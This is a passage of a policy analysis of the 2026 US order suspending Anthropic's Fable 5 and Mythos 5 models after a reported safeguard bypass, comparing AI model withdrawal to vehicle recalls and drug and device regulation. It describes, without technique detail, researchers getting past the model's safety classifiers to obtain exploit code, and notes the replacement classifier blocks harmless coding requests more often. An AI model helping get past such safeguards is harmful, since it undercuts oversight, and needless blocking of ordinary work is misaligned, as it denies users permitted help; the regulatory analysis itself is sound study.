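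The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so giving them access amounts to slowly releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review finds that the treatment of object code, the form of a program that computers run, weakens this argument. Experts can, with much effort, recover source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

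*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack. This would support restricting dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably keep dangerous answers from foreign users.

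Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item, and a law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the first ground, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using either to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

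Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's case was. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument for the order, which is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model, having both civilian and military uses, is the kind of capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The argument for control seems strong when someone takes a copy of the weights abroad, but weak when a Canadian asks Fable 5 to debug a website.

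Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company described the harm to its business as "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

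### What Lutnick left unexplained

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. He didn't identify the military intelligence use that worried him, or explain why a rule about a few countries should keep Fable 5 from people in Britain and Canada. He also set no conditions for lifting the order, which was to last "until further notice". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

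On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked which technical tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required by the law on emerging technologies.

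S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied at a House hearing in July that a phone call was the basis for the order and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing body. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-offs that licence applications do. That answer seems to fit the military intelligence regulation better than the law on emerging technologies, which has its own process.

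The lack of explanation encouraged suspicion about the administration's motives. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The administration may well have acted out of real concern about hacking, but outsiders had no good way to tell without the evidence.

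### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said that a credible partner had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain what they needed to make a cyber weapon work. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

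Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had got very little from Fable 5. The model had identified some software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, three weaker models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, only routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers block as part of their safety margin.

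These comparisons are good evidence that the Amazon findings gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass itself was harmless, because someone might also use it on harder problems. A better test would be to try the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 succeeded, the bypass would be dangerous even if the first findings were ordinary. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from such a test, although it says the technique reached only borderline behaviour, which implies that Fable 5 would have failed.

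Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but others largely agreed with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two theories of when to restrict a model. Under the first, the decision depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, and Anthropic's comparisons would nearly settle it. Under the second, a sensitive capability is reason enough to restrict a model, even if other models have it. Hoefer thinks the second theory deserves more weight than critics give it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

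It is hard to defend the order with the second theory, because that theory would also apply to GPT-5.5. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argues that officials who believed in such restrictions should have sent letters to other developers too. The government wasn't concerned only about Anthropic, since it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June, but it left GPT-5.5 on sale.

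Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its Mythos models were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word". The criticism has some merit. Officials had heard for two months that the underlying model was too dangerous for the public, so they had good reason to take a bypass seriously, and on 12 June they may not have known how far it went. A short emergency restriction was therefore easier to justify than one that continued after Anthropic had shown that weaker models could do the same things.

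### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Opus 4.8, the substitute for Fable 5, was among the models that could find the same flaws, so the patch stopped Fable 5 from doing something Opus 4.8 could apparently still do. That makes sense if the behaviour was harmless, as Anthropic believed, but it was a strange remedy if the government thought the ability itself was dangerous.

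CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown.

The two models came back at different times:

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
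| 26–30 June | Off for everyone | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Public, with the new classifier | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it, which helps explain why it returned first.

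Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

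Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give government testers earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help the testers. It will also quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards so that officials can test them. It also promised computing power for government testing and research.

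These commitments would do little about an outdated capability assessment. The government's tests happen before a broad release, and Anthropic didn't promise to repeat them later. The promise to share information covers jailbreaks and misuse, but the hobbyist's agent program in the water company example is neither of these until somebody uses it in an attack. Anthropic could also promise to tell CAISI whenever a re-test shows that a deployed model can do more than Anthropic had reported.

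### Whether the shutdown was proportionate

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the letter. In the hypothetical EU timeline, even the fastest route to a withdrawal took 50 days. The American withdrawal was faster because Lutnick didn't have to publish evidence or consult anyone, and because Anthropic ran a closed model and chose to obey. The same letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

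Customers had to react just as quickly. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for Fable 5 in places they might overlook, such as sales software, coding tools and systems that automatically switch to the newest model. Switching to Opus 4.8 kept many of these tools and systems running, though some customers would have had to check it before relying on it.

Nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using the bypass but barred a British hospital's security team. Rozenshtein points out that it also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. When Anthropic shut out everyone, it stopped the American criminal too, but it also cut off all the legitimate users the order had not barred.

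A narrower restriction might have worked. Officials could have asked Anthropic to use Opus 4.8 for a few days to answer every request that looked security-related. If they objected that the bypass worked because the classifiers failed to recognise such requests, Anthropic could have limited Fable 5 to verified businesses while it built the patch. This would have required some identity checks, but not proof of every user's nationality.

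Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that no developer can make a useful model impossible to jailbreak, so a government that expects perfect safeguards may end up with no useful models. Anthropic made a similar point on the night of the shutdown, warning that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. That warning is fair if any bypass is enough for a recall, but it would be much weaker if the government acted only on bypasses that gave attackers a substantial new ability.

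Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in a letter of 3 August that customers who fear another sudden shutdown may choose Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. The price rise is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost its main model for 18 days would have good reason to want a backup.

### A power without an appeal

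Nobody involved disputed that governments should sometimes be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the order, Amodei had called for governments to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. On 12 June, Anthropic repeated that it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The order offered little protection of that kind. Spencer Fane notes that even the letter lifting the controls did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if controls were imposed again. Customers had no part in the talks, though they suffered much of the harm. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

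Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler defended the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. At the same hearing, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the June executive order, which describes its reviews as voluntary. Developers might cooperate more readily after hearing that, but they might also be more reluctant to tell anyone about a jailbreak, since Amazon's report had led to a worldwide shutdown.

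The U.S. Senate letter asked the administration to explain how affected companies could rebut its evidence and seek reconsideration. It also asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks, fixable weaknesses and capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk. The answer strongly affects how long a suspension lasts. Anthropic could patch Fable 5 within 18 days because it already had a team and classifiers built for the danger. A developer that had wrongly rated a model as harmless and released it with light safeguards might need months to build equivalent protection. If the order lasted "until further notice", the developer's customers would not know whether to wait or switch to another model.

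## Vehicle recalls and software remedies

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, he set no conditions for the model's return. Under American vehicle law, by contrast, a carmaker that reports a dangerous defect must stop selling the affected vehicles but can resume once it has repaired them. The law also specifies who must report the defect, how quickly, and who pays for the repair. Some recalls now require only a software update, which is much closer to what an AI developer would have to do than replacing an airbag.

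### How a recall works

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, regulators write safety standards and each carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet them. A new model doesn't need government approval, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check compliance afterwards. Tesla, for example, certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and put it into commercial service on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry that day into the technical data behind the certification.

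Makers then regularly send NHTSA early-warning data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims that might point to a defect. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026, a petitioner sent three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

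A recall begins when the maker or NHTSA determines that a vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails to meet minimum standards, the two grounds given on NHTSA's *Recalls* page. The process then runs as follows:

1. The maker reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it determined, or should have determined, that the defect affects safety.
2. The maker may not sell the affected vehicles or equipment until it has repaired them, as NHTSA reminds companies in its recall letters.
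3. The maker writes to the registered owners, normally within 60 days, after sending NHTSA a draft.
4. The maker repairs the vehicle free of charge, replaces it or refunds the owner.
5. The maker reports how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones.
6. If the repair may not have worked, NHTSA can open a "recall query" and, if necessary, order the maker to do more.

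### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay alert and take over when needed. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

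NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, four and a half months later. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and gives further reasons for doubting the update. Part of the update required the owner to opt in and was easy for a driver to reverse. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but weren't part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

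Twenty crashes among two million cars are weak evidence that the update failed, because no update would prevent every crash. NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

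Other software repairs have caused less trouble. Quartz (2026) reported in June that NHTSA had closed an investigation into power steering failures after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and fixed them remotely. Engineers can measure the voltage irregularities and circuit board stress that caused that fault, whereas the effectiveness of Autopilot's warnings depends on how drivers respond to them. NHTSA also closed its investigation of Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla drive itself to its owner in a car park, after Tesla had issued six updates. Electrek quotes the agency as saying that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

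### How many vehicles get the repair

Over-the-air updates reach a far larger share of recalled vehicles than workshop repairs do. Tesla's first quarterly report on the Autopilot recall showed that it had updated 89.7% of the cars. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8%, leaving 23,728 cars without the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). When a recall needs a workshop visit, owners get about three-quarters of the vehicles repaired, by a common rough estimate.

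The completion rate measures how widely a maker has distributed a repair, but not whether the repair works. NHTSA's doubts about Autopilot concerned cars that already had the update.

A carmaker that issues an over-the-air update as a recall has legal duties that don't apply to an ordinary update. It must explain the defect in public, count the repaired cars and answer a recall query if the update fails. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected to calling such updates recalls, since nobody brings the car back.

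### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. It described the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then drives on too early: the first known case |
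| October | Engineers find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 vehicles |
| 2 December | The company's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its report with NHTSA |

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. Before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

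Every car already had the fix before the recall, but the recall put the date of the repair on record, and NHTSA later used that date to check whether the repair had worked. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations it had identified came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, is examining one such incident from 12 January. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026).

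The fact that most of the violations came after the repair may sound worse than it is. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and NHTSA may have counted violations for much longer afterwards. For instance, if there were ten violations in the first two months and twelve in the next ten, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, and the repair would be incomplete but still useful.

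Waymo has had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and each time the company restricted freeway driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the recall that followed. Waymo began updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later. Between 1 October and 9 November, it recorded another 11 incidents involving closed lanes, with no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then ended freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo is still working on a permanent fix.

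### What would work for a hosted model

Waymo is in much the same position as an AI developer with a closed model, because it owns every affected vehicle and can update or stop them all. Waymo told NHTSA that it had no owners or dealers to notify, but the AI developer would still have to warn customers who have built products on its model.

A short reporting deadline would be easy to copy. In the water company example, the developer confirmed the hobbyist's result on a Monday, so a five-day rule would require it to tell the regulator by the following Monday, day 7. In the earlier EU timeline, the first report was due on day 32, after an attack. The deadline should run from the day the developer reproduces the result on the deployed model. If it ran from the day a committee declared the old assessment wrong, a developer could delay its report by postponing the committee's meeting.

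Vehicle recalls also allow temporary repairs, which would suit a developer that needs months to build a good classifier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded these changes as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent one. An AI developer that began with a broad block could likewise have to send the regulator a second report when it had something better, since a hasty block could otherwise quietly become permanent.

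The ban on sales would need changing for hosted AI models. A carmaker can stop selling new cars while existing owners keep driving theirs. But a hosted model supplies something new with every answer, so a literal ban would shut it down for everyone until the developer finished the repair, even if only one use was dangerous. Banning only the dangerous use would be closer to what Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways but kept them on city streets.

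Recall queries may be the most useful part of the vehicle recall system to borrow. A developer that adds a classifier to a hosted model can report 100% completion within days, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from the completion rate about whether the fix works. The regulator would have to repeat the dangerous-capability test on the repaired model, much as NHTSA tested Tesla's warnings with the camera obscured. It would also have to keep testing because attackers, unlike road hazards, look for ways around a fix. And it would need to move faster than NHTSA did on Autopilot. If a query took two and a half years, the developer would probably have retired the model before the regulator reached a conclusion.

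### Whether too much ability is a defect

The idea of a defect is harder to apply to AI. Waymo's cars did something the company didn't want. The model in the water company example works as its developer intended, but too well, so a regulator looking for a fault might not find one.

The Autopilot recall suggests a way around this. The defect in that case was that Tesla's controls did too little to prevent foreseeable misuse. By the same reasoning, the water company developer's product is defective because its safeguards are too weak for what the model can do. A developer could object that Tesla's inattentive drivers weren't trying to crash, whereas a hacker means to cause harm, and that nobody recalls a car because bank robbers can escape in it. The objection has some force for general-purpose abilities. It is much weaker if the developer has set a capability threshold for hacking, because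 it did so expecting attackers to try to use the model.

The other ground for a recall, failure to meet a minimum standard, fits AI better. A carmaker has to recall a vehicle that fails a safety standard even if the failure has caused no crashes. Lawmakers could set a capability threshold and list the safeguards that a model above it must have. If a re-test found a deployed model above the threshold without those safeguards, the developer would have to fix it, and nobody would need to prove a defect. This depends on someone outside the company writing the standard. A carmaker certifies its vehicles against public rules it can't change, but AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and can revise them.

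A clear standard would also make it easier to act before anyone is hurt. NHTSA's investigation forms have rows for crashes, injuries and deaths, and Tesla recalled Autopilot only after fatal crashes. Cars have many small accidents that can reveal a defect before a larger accident happens, but serious misuse of an AI model may be rare and hidden.

### Finding the copies

Carmakers can find most of the vehicles they recall because each one has an identification number and states keep records of who owns it. Tesla's reports on the Autopilot recall list no owners it couldn't notify. These records also allow NHTSA to calculate a completion rate, which requires knowing how many vehicles need the repair. Nobody keeps records of who holds copies of a model with published weights, so its developer couldn't notify those people or calculate a completion rate.

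Vehicle law also has no calendar trigger for re-testing. A carmaker must report early-warning data at regular intervals, but it doesn't have to re-test a five-year-old model to see whether its original certification still holds. Scheduled safety reviews of products already in use are more common in drug regulation.

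## Recalls and follow-up studies for drugs and medical devices

In the EU, the maker of a new medicine has to keep reassessing it while it is on sale, even if nobody has reported a problem. At set dates, the company writes a periodic safety update report, which weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks using everything known up to a cut-off date. Regulators then decide whether to ask for more research or change the advice to doctors and patients, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*.

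### A schedule that slows down

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) set the standard reporting timetable. A company had to report every six months during a medicine's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. This makes sense for a drug because the molecule stays the same, so surprises become rarer as more people take it and regulators learn more about it.

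Since 2012, regulators have set the interval between safety reports separately for each substance. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons for asking for reports more often, including limited safety data, a new group of patients and a potential for misuse. Old medicines with no pressing safety issues can go much longer between reports. When regulators drew up the first list of intervals, they gave 1,880 of its 3,349 entries an interval of 13 years.

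That would have brought a very large number of reports in 2025, so the team built a statistical model to spread them out. They fitted it to regulators' judgments about 45 substances. In the model, one safety signal that had led to regulatory action shortened the interval by about five months, roughly as much as 21 individual reports of side effects.

The declining timetable would suit AI badly because a deployed model, unlike a drug, can become stronger when somebody publishes a clever agent program, as happened with the water company developer's model. The six-month updates in the EU's AI code are closer to what a deployed model needs, and a model that people use for only two years would never leave the drug timetable's six-month stage anyway. The adjustable part of the timetable is more useful, since a regulator could shorten a model's interval whenever public agent programs made a large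 gain on a standard set of hacking tasks.

EMA also assesses medicines with the same active substance together, even when different companies sell them. An AI regulator could similarly run the hobbyist's program on every model of comparable ability, whoever made it. Under the drug rules, authorities can request a report at any time, and a company must keep reporting while its product is suspended. The AI equivalent would be to re-test a model during a suspension, so that the evidence is ready for the decision on whether to lift it.

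These rules will change under a reform of EU medicines law. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the EU published the reform on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028.

### How Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

Regular reports help only if somebody can recognize the harm. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 people, published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

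A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which ruled out that explanation. People taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

The increase was visible only with a comparison group, and an individual doctor could hardly have noticed it. Among 100 patients followed for a year, a doctor would expect about 0.8 such events without the drug and 1.5 with it, and would already have seen heart attacks in similar patients for years.

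Harm from AI misuse is even harder to trace to a product than harm from a drug or device. Companies suffer break-ins whether or not attackers use AI, and victims rarely know whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Researchers also can't run a randomized trial that gives a model to some criminals and not to others. A regulator therefore can't measure the rate of harm a model causes, and a deployed model could make attacks much more common before anyone linked the increase to it.

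However, capability is easier to study than harm. Merck and the FDA needed years of data from patients to settle whether naproxen explained the first result. A developer who gets a puzzling score can run the old and new agent programs on the same model weights within days. This is a good reason to base AI reassessment on tests instead of reported harm.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

Before 2007, the FDA could request changes to a drug's label, but its authority was relatively limited, according to FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes* (2012). That year, Congress let the agency require studies after approval, order label changes and restrict how a drug is used. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, links the restrictions to public alarm over Vioxx and other drugs.

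Required studies would be the easiest of these powers to adapt. A regulator could tell the water company developer to test its deployed model with the hobbyist's program, on a set number of tasks and by a set date. The date matters because follow-up studies can go unfinished for years. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, though some of those were voluntary agreements, which the FDA has less power to enforce. An AI model would be obsolete long before a five-year deadline.

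Correcting a system card is roughly equivalent to changing a drug label. The FDA can require a new warning when it has information that counts as new since approval under its *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013). A regulator could likewise make a developer correct a claim in its system card that its model can't break into networks. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* describes draft guidance from 2025 that extends the drug rule to some cases where a medicine has become less effective. An equivalent rule for AI might cover a classifier that no longer blocks attacks.

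Warnings on drug labels work because doctors and patients want to avoid the harm. A public warning that an AI model is good at attacking water utilities would help the utilities prepare, but it would also tell attackers which model to use. The regulator might have to give utilities the details privately and publish only the new rating.

The third power, a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), is for drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks only under special conditions. The FDA may require doctors to get certified, for example, or patients to enrol in a register. The US Code (2016) requires the company to assess the programme within 18 months, within three years and again in the seventh year. FDA staff can make these assessments more or less frequent, or end them in some circumstances.

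Those dates are for checking whether the restrictions work, and the access tiers for Astra and Argon have no such schedule. Restrictions on an AI model would need to be checked much sooner, perhaps one, three and six months after they begin. At each date the developer would report how many people it had approved, how many accounts it had closed for misuse, and whether current jailbreaks worked.

### Why removing a drug takes so long

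The FDA can't order a recall of most drugs. It can do so for controlled substances, such as opioids, and for biological products, such as vaccines. For other drugs, it asks companies to recall them, and they usually agree, partly because the agency can publicise the danger and go to court to seize the product. Many of these recalls concern contaminated or mislabelled batches, so the drug itself stays on the market.

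The FDA has to withdraw a drug's approval to remove it from the market against its maker's wishes, and the company can ask for a hearing first. The agency approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run another trial. In March 2019 that trial showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, held a hearing two years later and withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023. The withdrawal came 30 months after the proposal and about four years after the trial result.

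Makena's main problem was that it didn't work, so the delay was less dangerous than it would have been for a drug that killed people. The law also allows the health secretary to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, with a hearing for the company afterwards. The government used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug.

The AI Kill Switch bill would also require the company to obey first and object afterwards. The FDA can suspend a new drug's approval because a company may not sell the drug without one, but no American regulator approves AI models before their release, so there is no approval to suspend. A law would have to create either a licence or, as the bill would, a separate power to stop supply.

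### How Tysabri came back

The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri shows how a dangerous product can return to the market. It cut relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial, and the FDA approved it on 23 November 2004. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after learning that patients had developed PML, a rare brain infection that often kills or disables.

Specialists then re-examined about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials. They confirmed three cases, two of them fatal. One of the dead was a patient with Crohn's disease whose doctors had attributed the death to a brain tumour. The estimated risk was about 1 in 1,000, but with only three cases the true figure could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

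Such a rare harm is easy to miss before approval. If each patient has a risk r and a trial includes n patients, then

chance of seeing no case = (1 − r)^n

If the risk of an adverse event is 1 in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of having no cases. With 3,000 patients, the chance falls to 5%.

Many patients wanted the drug back, and an FDA advisory panel unanimously supported its return. The agency allowed sales again on 5 June 2006 under a controlled distribution programme called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and every patient had to register. Nurses went through a checklist before each infusion, and doctors reported on patients after three months, six months and every six months from then on.

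Patients still developed the infection under the programme. By the end of February 2012, Biogen had counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, about twice the early estimate. But researchers had good records of who had taken the drug and for how long, so they could identify the patients most at risk. Patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML had a risk of about 0.09 per 1,000 or less. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken certain other drugs and had used Tysabri for more than two years. Doctors could then steer the second group towards other treatments.

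A developer could run a similar programme for a model that turned out to be too capable. It would register users, check each request for a dangerous task, and look for patterns that separate risky users from safe ones. Closed deployment makes some of this easier than it was for Tysabri, because the developer can log every request directly instead of relying on nurses.

The resulting numbers would be less informative, though. Attackers hide what they do, so the developer would know how many people used the model but not how many did harm. One user who finds a way around the safeguards can also teach thousands of others on the same day, whereas one patient's infection doesn't raise the next patient's risk. A year of safe use by 99,571 customers would therefore be weak evidence that the following week would be safe.

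### Rules for medical devices

The FDA has stronger recall powers over medical devices than over drugs. A maker that repairs or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this within ten working days of starting. A company that does nothing therefore never faces this deadline, a weakness that the five-day rule for vehicle defects avoids.

The FDA then puts each recall in a class. Class I is for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, Class II for those that may cause temporary or reversible harm or have a remote chance of causing serious harm, and Class III for those unlikely to hurt anyone. When serious harm or death is reasonably probable, the agency can order a company to stop distributing a device and warn its users. After offering a hearing, it can change the order to a mandatory recall. It has rarely needed to, since most companies act before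 they receive an order.

For certain higher-risk devices, including many implants, the FDA can also order surveillance studies. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and normally has to follow the devices for up to three years.

| Device rule | AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a correction or removal | Notice of any rollback, withdrawal or new block made for safety | A general duty to report before anyone is harmed |
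| Recall classes | Public rating of how serious a new capability finding is | An agreed scale that covers more than jailbreaks |
| Mandatory recall | Order to stop answering some or all requests | Clear legal power in the US, and any means of reaching published weights |
| Surveillance study | Ordered tests with new agent programs, plus a search of stored conversations | Exposure data for copies that the developer doesn't host |

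Recall classes would be easy to introduce and would help customers a lot. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, a hospital using it couldn't tell whether the cause was a grave danger or a minor one. A class published on the first day would have given the hospital some idea of how long an outage to plan for. For a newly discovered ability, the class should depend on how much harm an attacker could do with it and how many people already have access to it.

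### Change plans agreed in advance

Some medical devices contain AI that their makers want to keep improving. A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

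For example, a company might plan to retrain software that finds tumours on scans, and to release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. The FDA checks this plan once instead of checking every version.

This would suit the hypothetical model described earlier, which gains 0.2 percentage points on a dangerous task every night. If the plan allowed a total gain of 5 points between full assessments, the developer would have to stop and re-test after 25 nights.

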